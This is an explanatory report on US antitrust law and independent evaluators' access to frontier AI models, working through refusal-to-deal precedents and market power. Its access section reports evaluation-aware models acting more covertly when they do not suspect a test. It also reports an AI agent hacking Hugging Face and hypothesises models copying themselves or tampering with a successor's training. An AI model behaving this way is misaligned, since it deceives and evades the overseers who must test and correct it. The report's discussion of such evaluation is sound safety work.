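# Independent evaluators' access to frontier AI models: refusal to deal, essential facilities and Trinko's regulatory-oversight element

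## What evaluators ask for, and what a refusal to deal is

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train some of the most capable AI models. Independent evaluators are outside bodies that test these models, or the developers' safety practices, and reach their own conclusions. They look for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, and for misbehaviour, such as deceiving users or evading oversight. In the United States they mostly depend on the developer's permission, because the developer controls the model and decides who may test it, in what form and for how long.

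Antitrust law, which protects competition between businesses, is one of the few bodies of US law that can require a private company to supply someone it wants to turn away. A refusal to deal is a company's decision not to supply someone, and US antitrust law forbids it only in narrow cases. Lower courts have also developed an essential facilities doctrine, under which a monopolist must sometimes share a facility that competitors need and cannot duplicate. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a dispute over access to a local telephone network, the Supreme Court read the duty to deal narrowly and declined to endorse the essential facilities doctrine, partly because regulators could already order the sharing. Whether any of this law could help an evaluator against a dominant developer depends a good deal on what the evaluator wanted.

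### Independent evaluation

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, call an evaluation independent when the evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and interpretation, and can report their findings without undue influence from the developer or infrastructure provider. They add that, in practice, the evaluator must be able to run and repeat its tests and to continue its work over time. Better-known evaluators include METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models; Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models; and the UK government's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023.

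Developers have their own reasons to give outside evaluators access. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says outside assessors bring methodological independence and specialised expertise, though it regards their work as a complement to internal safety processes rather than a replacement for them. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. An evaluator can read the sensitive material and report their conclusions to the public.

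Developers have no general duty to act on what evaluators tell them. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* counted 1,120 findings about frontier models in 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, the developer had publicly documented no specific and proportionate response that it attributed to the finding. Developers may have fixed some of these problems without disclosing it, so the figure is better evidence about accountability than about safety.

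### Three kinds of access

The simplest request an evaluator can make is for ordinary API access, which means paid use of a released model on the terms any customer gets. (An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send the model a prompt and receive its answer.) An evaluator can then put the same question to a model thousands of times, compare rival models, try to get around a model's safeguards and repeat the tests after each update. It can also see the product as the public sees it. In August 2026 the nonprofit lab Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who appears to be using them. Transluce kept the tasks fixed and varied the identity presented to the model. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the effects were small on average, but answers to apparent employees of AI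 labs tended to be more cautious. A tester inside the company might therefore miss something that an ordinary customer would see.

Ordinary API access has two limits. The model is already on sale, so the public is already exposed to any danger the evaluator finds. The evaluator also sees only the model's inputs and outputs, an arrangement researchers call black-box access.

Pre-release access is permission to test a model before it is on sale, often with some safeguards switched off. An evaluator who finds a dangerous capability can then report it while the developer still has time to delay the release or strengthen the safeguards. Testing without safeguards also shows which capabilities a user could access if the safeguards failed. The time offered for testing before release has ranged from less than a week to more than twenty working days. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy paper from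 a US think tank, states that METR, Apollo Research and the US government's own testing centre all lack the time and model access they need for rigorous tests.

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which can distort the results. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the AI auditing institute AVERI, describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3 model. The model wrote out its reasoning before acting, and sometimes speculated there that it was being tested. When the researchers removed that speculation, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such speculation into other runs, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who relied on the original behaviour would have underestimated the problem by nearly half. A customer cannot run this experiment, because it requires editing the model's reasoning midway.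 Apollo Research therefore asks for more than an early copy of the product: the raw reasoning text, permission to train the model further, and versions with fewer safeguards.

It also asks for the model's activations, the internal numerical values a model computes as it produces an answer. These can carry information that the written reasoning leaves out. Anthropic used probes on the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unspoken awareness of being tested in 6.5% of cases, while the model voiced such awareness in 0.8%.

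Access to activations counts as internal access, which covers what the developer never sells: training checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training), the weights (the numbers set in training that make up the model), monitoring records and staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (29 September 2026) gives the fullest statement of why evaluators want this access. It notes that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Such testing could not have caught the year's best-known incident, in which an OpenAI agent hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may appear while a company uses a model internally, long before any release. A misaligned model might run unauthorised copies of itself or tamper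 with the training of its successor. Other risks depend on the company as much as on the model. For example, evaluators cannot find out by prompting a model whether the monitoring system covers every internal use, because that depends on the company's procedures.

Apollo Research proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company with access equivalent to an employee's. It has a commercial and professional interest in this proposal, but people with less at stake make similar demands. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need "access to people, primarily", because even a million documents are useless without anyone to explain them. Chiodo was also wary of embedding evaluators, because auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff may find it hard to criticise them.

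### Access by consent

METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, the company's assessment of the dangers of its own models, show what evaluators can learn from different degrees of internal access. For the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR worked solely from the internal version of the report and called the exercise "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker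 than the public evidence suggested, which an evaluator with only an API account could not have learned.

For the November review, Anthropic supplied much more: a private version of the Risk Report and extensive other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risks had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The two reviews cover different sections of the Risk Report, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the additional access.

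In METR's October review, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the text. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that they made minor changes after feedback from the company but changed none of their conclusions. In November Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. The later terms are better for the evaluator. Still, METR got both sets of terms by agreement, and a company can generally decline to renew such an agreement.

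Much the same is true of the wider access that developers granted that autumn. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. It had earlier promised stronger outside assessment and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of company pledges. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, and Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that nobody was forcing it to. Evaluators without such an invitation are in a weaker position. Adan and colleagues cite earlier research showing that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing their access or facing legal threats. An evaluator that fears losing its account has a reason to soften its report, even if the developer makes no threat.

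Governments can lose access too. Leading developers had voluntarily let the UK AI Security Institute test models before release. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, with the stated aim of making sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the Politico report to Bloomberg the next day. The companies had launched several models that week, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Anthropic had already withheld another model, Mythos 5.1, from the institute. OpenAI declined to comment, and the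 press reports do not establish that it withheld a model.

Accounts also differ on how much pressure the White House applied. Most describe a request, but Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the White House "ordered" the companies to stop sharing. The difference is legally important because a company that goes along with a request has still made its own decision.

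The hold lasted only a few weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position (carried by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The UK government confirmed the next day that testing before release would continue. Asked whether the arrangement would last, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be clear-eyed about how permanent any outcome is (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

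By December the institute had pre-release access again. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, draws on the institute's own pre-deployment testing. The results include a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out in November, and this suggests that at least some of the testing took place after the September hold. The institute had regained its earlier voluntary arrangement but had gained no right to insist on it.

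### The structure of US antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust statute, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Courts have long read it to forbid only unreasonable restraints. It applies only when at least two separate parties have made an agreement, so it may apply if two developers agree to stop working with the same evaluator, but not if each decides to do so independently.

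Section 2 forbids monopolization and attempts or conspiracies to monopolize, and it is the provision that can apply to a company acting alone. The Supreme Court gave the standard definition of monopolization in *United States v. Grinnell Corp.* (1966), a case about companies that controlled most of the US market in centrally monitored burglar and fire alarms. The defendant must have monopoly power, which is the power to control prices or exclude competition in a defined market. It must also have acquired or kept that power wilfully, through anticompetitive conduct, rather than through a better product, business skill or historical accident.

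Both parts are necessary. A company may lawfully hold a monopoly that it won by making the best product, and a company without market power may turn customers away for almost any reason without monopolizing. A refusal to deal bears on the conduct part of *Grinnell*, so even one that looks unreasonable cannot make up for a lack of monopoly power. A claim of attempted monopolization requires less than a full monopoly, but the plaintiff must show a specific intent to monopolize and a dangerous probability of success.

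The Department of Justice can sue directly under the Sherman Act, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue the same conduct under its own statute. State attorneys general can also sue. Private parties rely on the Clayton Act of 1914, which lets anyone injured in their "business or property" recover three times their damages and anyone threatened with a loss seek an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop. An evaluator would usually sue for the injunction, because it wants access to the model more than damages. Foreign governments can sue too, as the Supreme Court held in *Pfizer v. Government of India* (1978), although Congress later limited most of them to recovering their actual losses.

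Private plaintiffs, unlike the federal enforcement agencies, must show antitrust injury, which is harm that flows from reduced competition and not merely from the defendant's conduct. This requirement fits poorly with evaluators' concerns. The Sherman Act protects competition, and a refusal that leaves the public unaware of a dangerous model does not in itself reduce competition, however serious it may be.

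### Developer D and evaluator E

A hypothetical case can show how each of these rules applies. D is a frontier developer that sells access to its models over the internet, and E is an independent evaluator. E has a paid API account on the same terms as any other customer, and D has also let E test new models before release. E then publishes a report criticising one of D's models. D responds by closing E's account, and also ends E's pre-release testing. When E asks for checkpoints from D's training runs to find out when in training the behaviour in its report first appeared, D rejects the request.

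E sees these as one grievance, but in law they are three quite different refusals. D closed an account for a service it sells to the public, and the timing suggests a motive. D also ended the pre-release testing, which it had once permitted E to do but had never offered to customers generally. The checkpoints are not for sale to anyone, and E has never had them. A court that ordered D to hand them over would therefore be creating a new relationship, whereas an order to reopen the account or resume the testing would restore an old one.

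No US court appears to have ruled on an antitrust claim by an evaluator against an AI developer that refused it access. The nearest precedents concern businesses such as telephone networks and ski resorts.

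## When one company's refusal to deal breaks US law

A company in the United States may generally choose whom it does business with. In *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919), the Supreme Court said that the Sherman Act does not restrict this freedom as long as the company has no purpose to create or maintain a monopoly. Much of the law on refusals to deal concerns what a monopolist must do before a court will infer such a purpose, and which innocent explanations will defeat the inference.

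The leading modern statement of the rule is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). A 1996 statute required Verizon to share parts of its New York telephone network with competitors. A law firm that bought its phone service from one of them, AT&T, accused Verizon of filling competitors' orders late or not at all to keep customers from switching. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, rejected the claim and gave three reasons for caution about forced sharing. Forced sharing may discourage investment, because the monopolist must give up part of what it builds and the rival can wait to use it. Courts would have to set prices, quantities and other terms, which they are badly suited to do. And making competitors negotiate with each other may help them collude.

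Some of these reasons apply less strongly to an evaluator. If E only wants to examine D's models, its access should do little to discourage D from building them, and the two have little to collude about. Having courts set the terms of access is still a concern, though it is smallest for the API account, which already has a public price. A court would still start from the general rule, and E would have to show that its claim fits an exception.

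### Aspen Skiing

The main exception comes from a dispute over lift tickets in Aspen, Colorado. Aspen Skiing Company (Ski Co.) owned three of the resort's four ski mountains, and a smaller company, Highlands, owned the fourth. In most seasons since 1962, when three independent companies ran the mountains then open, skiers had been able to buy a six-day ticket valid on all of them. The companies generally divided the revenue according to where people skied.

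Ski Co.'s president thought the joint ticket was taking revenue the company could have kept. For the 1977–78 season Ski Co. insisted on paying Highlands a fixed share, and Highlands accepted 15%. For the next season Ski Co. offered 12.5%, well below what Highlands had usually earned. One of Ski Co.'s directors later told a Highlands official that he had advocated making an offer Highlands "could not accept". Highlands rejected the 12.5% offer, and Ski Co. ended the ticket.

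Highlands then tried to create a substitute. It offered to buy Ski Co.'s daily tickets at the full retail price, but Ski Co. refused. A Ski Co. official explained that "we will not support our competition". Highlands also sold a package containing vouchers for Ski Co.'s mountains, backed by money in a local bank, but Ski Co. would not accept those either. Highlands' share of the Aspen market fell from 20.5% in 1976–77 to 11% in 1980–81. A jury found that Ski Co. had monopolized the market and set Highlands' damages at $2.5 million, which the trial court tripled. The court also ordered the companies to offer a joint ticket again.

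Justice Stevens, writing for the Supreme Court in *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands Skiing* (1985), upheld the verdict after looking at the effects on skiers, on Highlands and on Ski Co. itself. Skiers clearly preferred the joint ticket, which outsold Ski Co.'s three-mountain ticket by nearly two to one in the last season both were available. Nobody disputed the harm to Highlands. Perhaps most significantly, Ski Co. had turned away people who would have paid its normal price, even though accepting the vouchers would have cost it nothing.

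A company that gives up an easy profit usually expects to gain something by it. Ski Co. offered no convincing efficiency reason for doing so, so the jury could infer that it expected to gain from weakening its competitor. The lost profit alone would not support that inference, because companies often sacrifice short-term profit for ordinary reasons, such as offering a discount to attract new customers.

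In *Trinko* the Supreme Court placed *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability and distinguished Verizon's conduct from Ski Co.'s. Ski Co. had cooperated with its competitor Highlands voluntarily for years, presumably because it was profitable. Verizon dealt with its competitors only because a statute required it to, so the Court could not infer its motives from its reluctance. Ski Co. had also refused to sell to Highlands even at retail price, which suggested that it hoped to charge more once Highlands was weaker, whereas Verizon was reluctant to supply its competitors at a regulated price based on cost.

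The remaining difference, which the Court thought more fundamental, was that Verizon had never marketed the network elements its competitors wanted. Ski Co. already sold lift tickets to the public, and the power company in *Otter Tail* (1973), another case the law firm relied on, already carried electricity for other customers. Verizon's network elements existed "deep within the bowels of Verizon", and the company had to build new systems to let anyone else use them.

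### The account, the testing and the checkpoints

Closing E's account is the part of D's conduct that most closely resembles Ski Co.'s. D voluntarily dealt with E at its public price, then stopped, although E is still willing to pay that price. But the money D gives up may be trivial, so the sacrifice is weaker evidence than it was in Aspen, where tickets covering several mountains made up nearly 35% of the market. Highlands also competed with Ski Co., whereas E may be only a customer. If so, it is harder to see what D would gain in the market by weakening E.

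The end of pre-release testing fits *Aspen Skiing* in part. D had chosen to work with E and presumably benefited, for example from early warning of faults in its models. But pre-release testing has no retail price, and if E paid nothing for it, D lost no revenue by stopping. E would have to show that D gave up a benefit it valued from the testing itself. D also never sold this access to the public. Its position would be weaker, though, if it kept giving other evaluators the same early versions on the same terms, because E could then point to an existing practice from which D had excluded it.

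The checkpoints, which D has never sold to anyone or shared with E, resemble Verizon's network elements. Supplying them safely might require new storage and access controls, much as Verizon had to build an ordering system for its competitors. Some developers have begun to give selected evaluators employee-like access, which complicates the comparison slightly, since a developer with such a programme could not claim that outsiders never see its internal material. But such a programme is not a sale to the public, and E would almost certainly lose on this part of its claim.

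### When a company withdraws access to software

Courts have applied these rules several times to companies that first shared software or data and then stopped. In one case, Microsoft gave other software companies a test version of Windows 95 in June 1994, along with information about its programming interfaces. Some of these interfaces, called namespace extensions, let a program show and open files stored elsewhere on the computer. Novell, whose WordPerfect competed with Microsoft Word, planned to rely on them. In October Microsoft decided to withhold the extensions, and its chief executive, Bill Gates, wrote in an email that doing so would give Microsoft Office "a real advantage". Novell had to write its own replacement code and released its Windows 95 programs nine months after Windows 95 itself.

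Novell's antitrust suit against Microsoft went to trial in 2011. The jury could not agree, and the judge entered judgment for Microsoft. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, affirmed in *Novell v. Microsoft Corporation*. Gorsuch (2013), who wrote the opinion before joining the Supreme Court, read *Aspen Skiing* as having two requirements. The monopolist must have ended a voluntary and presumably profitable course of dealing, and in doing so it must have sacrificed short-term profit in a way that would be irrational except for the harm to competition. Novell met the first requirement but had no evidence of a sacrifice. Even if Microsoft lost some sales of Windows, it immediately gained sales of Office, and the court counted the company's profits as a whole.

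Gates's email did not change the result, because wanting to beat a competitor is a normal part of competition. Novell also argued that Microsoft had given false technical reasons for its decision. Gorsuch answered that Novell would have suffered the same delay if Microsoft had been honest, so the deception had not caused the harm. Under this reasoning, neither an internal message showing that D wanted to punish E for its report nor a false explanation for closing the account would establish liability by itself.

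In a footnote more useful to E, Gorsuch noted that Ski Co. had refused Highlands terms that it offered to everyone else, and that some courts treat this kind of discrimination as essential to a refusal-to-deal claim. He left open whether it is essential or merely helpful. E could easily show such discrimination for the closed account, since D still sells API access to the public.

In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit considered a case about data that a company had stopped sharing. AliveCor, a medical technology company, had made a feature for the Apple Watch called SmartRhythm. The feature used heart-rate readings from the watch's workout mode to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. In 2018 Apple introduced a more accurate algorithm for measuring heart rate during workouts. It shared the new readings with app developers and stopped sharing the old ones.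 SmartRhythm could no longer detect atrial fibrillation reliably, and AliveCor discontinued the feature. Around the same time, Apple released its own feature for detecting irregular heart rhythms.

The trial court granted Apple summary judgment, finding that no reasonable jury could side with AliveCor. In *AliveCor, Inc. v. Apple Inc.* (Friedland, 2026), the appeals court affirmed on different grounds. It assumed in AliveCor's favour that Apple could have improved the watch without cutting off the old data, but still classed the cut-off as a refusal to deal. Apple had never sold the old readings to consumers as a separate product. It had shared them with competing app makers to use in their own products, so AliveCor was in effect asking Apple to keep helping it compete. AliveCor did not argue that *Aspen Skiing* applied, so the court did not decide whether Apple had sacrificed profit. AliveCor's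 alternative claim under the essential facilities doctrine also failed.

On this reasoning, pre-release versions and checkpoints look more like Apple's heart-rate data than E's account does, because D sells API access as a separate product.

Phhhoto, a photo app that had grown quickly through its links with Instagram, did better as a plaintiff in New York two months later. *Phhhoto Survived a Motion Meta Usually Wins* (Blanquez, 2026) sets out its allegations against Meta, which owns Instagram. In February 2015 a Meta manager proposed integrating Phhhoto into Facebook's newsfeed, and Phhhoto shared details of its operations under a confidentiality agreement. On 31 March, while the talks continued, Meta cut off the interface that let Phhhoto's users find their Instagram friends. The manager told Phhhoto that Meta did not like how the app was growing through Instagram. In October Meta launched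 Boomerang, a similar app, on the day Phhhoto planned to announce its Android version. Phhhoto shut down in 2017.

On 30 March 2026 Judge Matsumoto denied Meta's motion to dismiss. The case will go to discovery, where each side must hand over evidence, on three of Phhhoto's six alleged injuries, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Fails to Fend Off Social Networking Services Monopoly Claim* (2026) also reported. Meta had argued that this was an ordinary refusal to deal, citing a 2023 appeals court decision that rejected a similar case brought by a group of states. According to Blanquez, the judge distinguished that case because the states had attacked Meta's general policy of denying access to competing apps, whereas Phhhoto complained of how Meta treated one company after approaching it, learning about its business and copying its product.

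E could make partly similar allegations if D had invited it to test new models, learned its methods and then ended the arrangement while using those methods itself. But a ruling on a motion to dismiss decides only whether the allegations could support a claim if true, and Phhhoto still has to prove them. The judge also treated Phhhoto as a nascent competitor, a young company that might have grown into a threat to Meta, so the ruling would be much less helpful to an evaluator with no competing product.

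### Wider and narrower readings of the exception

Courts disagree about how much a plaintiff must show to use *Aspen Skiing*. *Antitrust Antidote*, by Wong-Ervin, Sandford and colleagues, notes that some courts treat the end of a profitable course of dealing as necessary but not sufficient for the only exception to the general rule. The Tenth Circuit's test in *Novell* is also narrow, because any overall gain in profit can defeat the claim. The American Antitrust Institute filed a brief urging the full Tenth Circuit to rehear the case, and objected to requiring a short-term sacrifice. The disagreement matters for E because D may have sacrificed nothing if it profits by silencing a critic, even if it has no legitimate reason for closing the account.

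The Seventh Circuit favored the plaintiff more in a dispute over cable advertising. Comcast managed regional exchanges, called Interconnects, through which cable companies could sell advertising together. Viamedia sold advertising for some of Comcast's smaller competitors, which had used the exchanges for a decade. According to a commentary on JD Supra, Comcast told two of these competitors in June 2012 that they could continue only if they dropped Viamedia and hired Comcast's own advertising business. Viamedia alleged that Comcast was giving up fees by keeping the two companies out.

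The trial court dismissed Viamedia's refusal-to-deal claim against Comcast. According to the National Law Review, the court accepted that Viamedia had alleged earlier dealing and short-term losses, but held that it had not plausibly ruled out a rational, procompetitive purpose for the refusal. The Seventh Circuit reversed in *Viamedia, Inc. v. Comcast Corp.* (2020). Comcast asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, arguing that it let claims proceed despite valid business justifications and conflicted with the law in four other circuits. Viamedia (2020) replied that the trial court had wrongly resolved a factual dispute about the justification before hearing evidence. The Supreme Court declined to take the case.

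Much of this disagreement is about when E must rebut D's explanation for closing its account. Under the Seventh Circuit's approach, E could first use discovery to find out why D closed the account. Under a stricter approach, E might have to make D's explanation look implausible in its complaint, when D holds nearly all the evidence.

Some courts have found reasons not to apply the refusal-to-deal test. In *Chase Manufacturing v. Johns Manville* (2023), a dominant maker of pipe insulation had allegedly threatened to stop supplying distributors that bought from a new competitor. The Tenth Circuit, which also decided *Novell*, let the claim go forward because the alleged threats were aimed at keeping customers away from a competitor. In *Duke Energy Carolinas v. NTE Carolinas II* (2024), the Fourth Circuit considered an electricity company's campaign against a new entrant as a whole, without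 requiring each act to be unlawful on its own.

These decisions would help E only on different facts, such as if D told its business customers that they would lose access to its models if they hired E. If D only closes E's account after a critical report, courts are likely to call that a refusal to deal. Friedland quoted *Duke Energy* itself for the point that conduct in a well-defined category must meet that category's test. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered in northern California, so a suit against one of them could easily end up before the Ninth Circuit, which decided *AliveCor*.

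### D's reasons and how a court would test them

Even a monopolist may refuse to deal if it has a valid business reason, and D could offer several. It could say that E broke the terms of its account by trying to get around the model's safeguards, and that D cannot easily tell such tests from a real attack. It could also say that early access to an unreleased model risks leaks of confidential information, and that every outsider with access to checkpoints makes theft of the weights more likely. These concerns are real, but a company can still use them as a pretext.

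Stevens's opinion in *Aspen Skiing* shows how a court might tell the difference. He compared each of Ski Co.'s reasons with its behaviour elsewhere and with the solutions it had turned down. Ski Co. complained that it could not properly monitor where people used the joint ticket, yet it monitored its own three-mountain ticket using lift operators' counts. It called coupons cumbersome but accepted them at another resort. It said it did not want to associate itself with the inferior skiing at Highlands, but admitted it was willing to associate with what it considered inferior products elsewhere. Highlands had offered to pay a reputable accounting firm to count the skiers, and Ski Co. objected that it could not "control" the audit.

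A court could do the same with D. Misuse would be a less convincing explanation if D had known about E's methods for months and objected only after the report came out. It would also matter whether D had closed the accounts of other customers who ran similar tests, and whether it had first asked E to change its methods. On confidentiality, a court could ask why D did not rely on redaction, which Anthropic used in its agreements with METR. E could strengthen its position by offering to test on D's premises or accept security checks, as Highlands did with its accountants. If D rejected every such offer without discussion, a jury might doubt that security was its real concern.

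The same scrutiny could favour D. If E had published confidential details or stored model outputs carelessly, D would have a specific reason for refusing access that did not depend on the criticism. A government request to restrict access, like the White House's September 2026 request over the UK AI Security Institute, would also give D a reason unrelated to competition. The security reason is strongest for the checkpoints, because a stolen copy of the weights cannot be recalled.

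The rulings in *Phhhoto* show that the outcome can depend heavily on individual facts, even at an early stage. As Blanquez explains, Meta's later partnership with another company, GIPHY, gave it a legitimate explanation for abandoning its planned integration with Phhhoto. Meta's claim that users disliked automatic hashtags also succeeded, because Phhhoto offered nothing to rebut it. But Meta could not defeat the complaint about the friend-finding interface, because its own remark about Phhhoto's growth suggested an anticompetitive purpose.

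Even if a jury disbelieves everything D says, the most likely alternative explanation is that D wanted to avoid more bad publicity. A company without a monopoly could have the same motive, so under *Novell* the refusal would be rational even without any harm to competition. Showing pretext helps E only if D's real motive was to protect its market power.

A commercial customer may find it easier to argue that a refusal to deal weakened a competitor. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced the direct access to its Claude models that it sold to Windsurf, which makes an AI coding tool. Reports at the time said that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said at a TechCrunch conference that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing capacity. Windsurf had been paying for a product that Anthropic sold to others,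 as E does in the example. It also made a product that competed with Anthropic's own coding tool, so it could at least have made that argument.

Anthropic's reasons would have been hard to dismiss, though. Scarce computing capacity is an ordinary reason to choose between customers, and *Colgate* and *Trinko* generally protect a company that prefers not to supply its competitors. D could hardly claim that one evaluator's account strained its capacity, so its excuse might be weaker than Anthropic's. But E would have much more trouble showing that the cut-off harmed competition.

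Businesses that sue after losing an important supplier often fail because they do not show harm to competition in a properly defined market. When the makers of David protein bars bought the only producer of a particular fat substitute, three other food companies lost their supply and sued. Wong-Ervin and colleagues report that a New York court dismissed their claims for that reason in February 2026.

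## Monopoly power, competition with the evaluator, and the kind of harm that counts

Even if E proved that D had no good reason to turn it away, E would still have to show monopoly power and antitrust injury. E could propose any of three markets: frontier models sold by API, access to D's own models, or AI evaluation services. D's share could be anything from zero to 100%, depending on which market the court accepts.

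### How courts identify monopoly power

A market includes the products that buyers treat as reasonable substitutes for the defendant's. In *United States v. du Pont* (1956), the government accused du Pont of monopolizing cellophane. Du Pont made almost 75% of the cellophane sold in the US, but the Supreme Court decided that cellophane competed with foil, waxed paper and other flexible wrapping. Du Pont had less than 20% of that broader market, and it won the case. Economists often test a proposed market by asking whether a single company that controlled all of it could profitably raise prices by about 5%. If so many buyers would switch to other products that the increase would be unprofitable, the proposed market is too narrow.

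No statute sets the market share that amounts to a monopoly. Judge Learned Hand wrote in *Alcoa* (1945) that 90% was enough, that 60 or 64% was doubtful and that 33% certainly was not. Grinnell, the alarm company, had 87%. The Ninth Circuit said in 1997 that courts generally require about 65% for a preliminary showing. It has accepted smaller shares for attempted monopolization, including 44% in *Rebel Oil* (1995), but only where new companies could not easily enter and existing competitors could not expand. Even a very large share proves little if customers and competitors can quickly erode it.

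A plaintiff can also offer direct evidence of monopoly power, such as proof that the defendant cut output and raised prices above the competitive level. Such evidence is usually harder to find than market shares, but for AI models the shares are in dispute.

### Frontier models sold by API

*Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models* (Thomas, 2026) considers four measures of an AI developer's market share: revenue, tokens, downloads and web traffic. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes, and developers usually charge by the token. The available data rarely cover the whole market, and the four measures are hard to compare because they count different things. Revenue gives more weight to expensive models, while token counts give more weight to cheap models and to those that write at length. Downloads are relevant mainly to open-weight models, which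 anyone can run because the developer has published the weights, and a single download may serve one hobbyist or a million customers. Web traffic counts visits to a chatbot's site but not use of the model through an API.

Data from Vercel, a web-hosting company, show how far two of these measures can diverge. Vercel runs a gateway through which software teams send requests to models from many developers. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) gives these shares for July 2026, with the last row worked out by subtraction:

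| | Share of spending | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 65.1% | 29.8% |
| Four open-weight labs | 8.6% | 36% |
| Everyone else | 26.3% | about 34% |

The difference comes from price. Anthropic's share of spending was 2.18 times its share of tokens, while the ratio for all other labs together was 0.50, so an Anthropic token cost on average about 4.4 times as much as a token from the other labs. If D had Anthropic's figures, its share of spending would just reach the Ninth Circuit's 65%, but its share of tokens would be below the 33% that Hand thought was plainly too low.

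Spending is probably the better measure here, because a token from a cheap model and a token from the best model are hardly the same product. But Vercel valued every request at list price, so its figures leave out any discounts. Its customers are also unusual in having chosen a service that makes it easy to switch between developers. The figures change quickly too. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports that open-weight models were processing 56% of the gateway's tokens by August. The July figure was 36%, although it counted only four labs.

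Counting customers gives yet another answer. Fortune (2026) reported in September that only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp, a platform for managing company spending, used open-source or Chinese models. Both findings could be true if a few heavy users account for most of the open-weight tokens. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all current measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise".

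Thomas argues that when nobody can measure shares properly, defining the market, calculating shares and assessing power become a single inquiry into how much competition a company faces. E could start with Anthropic's prices. Anthropic received more than 60% of the gateway's spending in every month that Vercel measured, even as cheaper models took a growing share of the tokens. In coding, the largest use, it received more than 80%.

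D would answer that customers can leave whenever they like. Changing models on Vercel's gateway takes one line of code, and three in four of the larger teams changed at least a tenth of their mix of models in July. Cawley (2026) reported in November, in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release them*, that models on the gateway had a half-life of six weeks. Some prices have also fallen sharply, with Fortune reporting a 38% drop in OpenAI's effective price since the start of August.

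Easy switching does not prove that a developer lacks monopoly power, though. Economists have long criticised the cellophane decision because a monopolist raises its price until customers start to leave, so some customers' willingness to switch at today's price does not show that the price is competitive. Anthropic's high prices are also ambiguous evidence, since buyers may be paying more for a better model.

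A three-week suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 under export controls offers some evidence on monopoly power. When the model came back on 1 July, its daily volume returned almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it that month had never used it before. Many earlier users had apparently found an alternative they were content with, while plenty of other teams still thought the model worth its price.

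Whether D has monopoly power depends largely on whether the market includes open-weight models. According to MIT Sloan, Nagle and Yue found that open models averaged 89.6% of the performance of closed ones and usually caught up with a new closed model within 13 weeks. They calculated that users of another gateway, OpenRouter, could cut their costs by more than 70% by switching to better-scoring open models. D could cite the similar performance as evidence that the models are substitutes. E could reply that if they were, more users would have switched to save that much.

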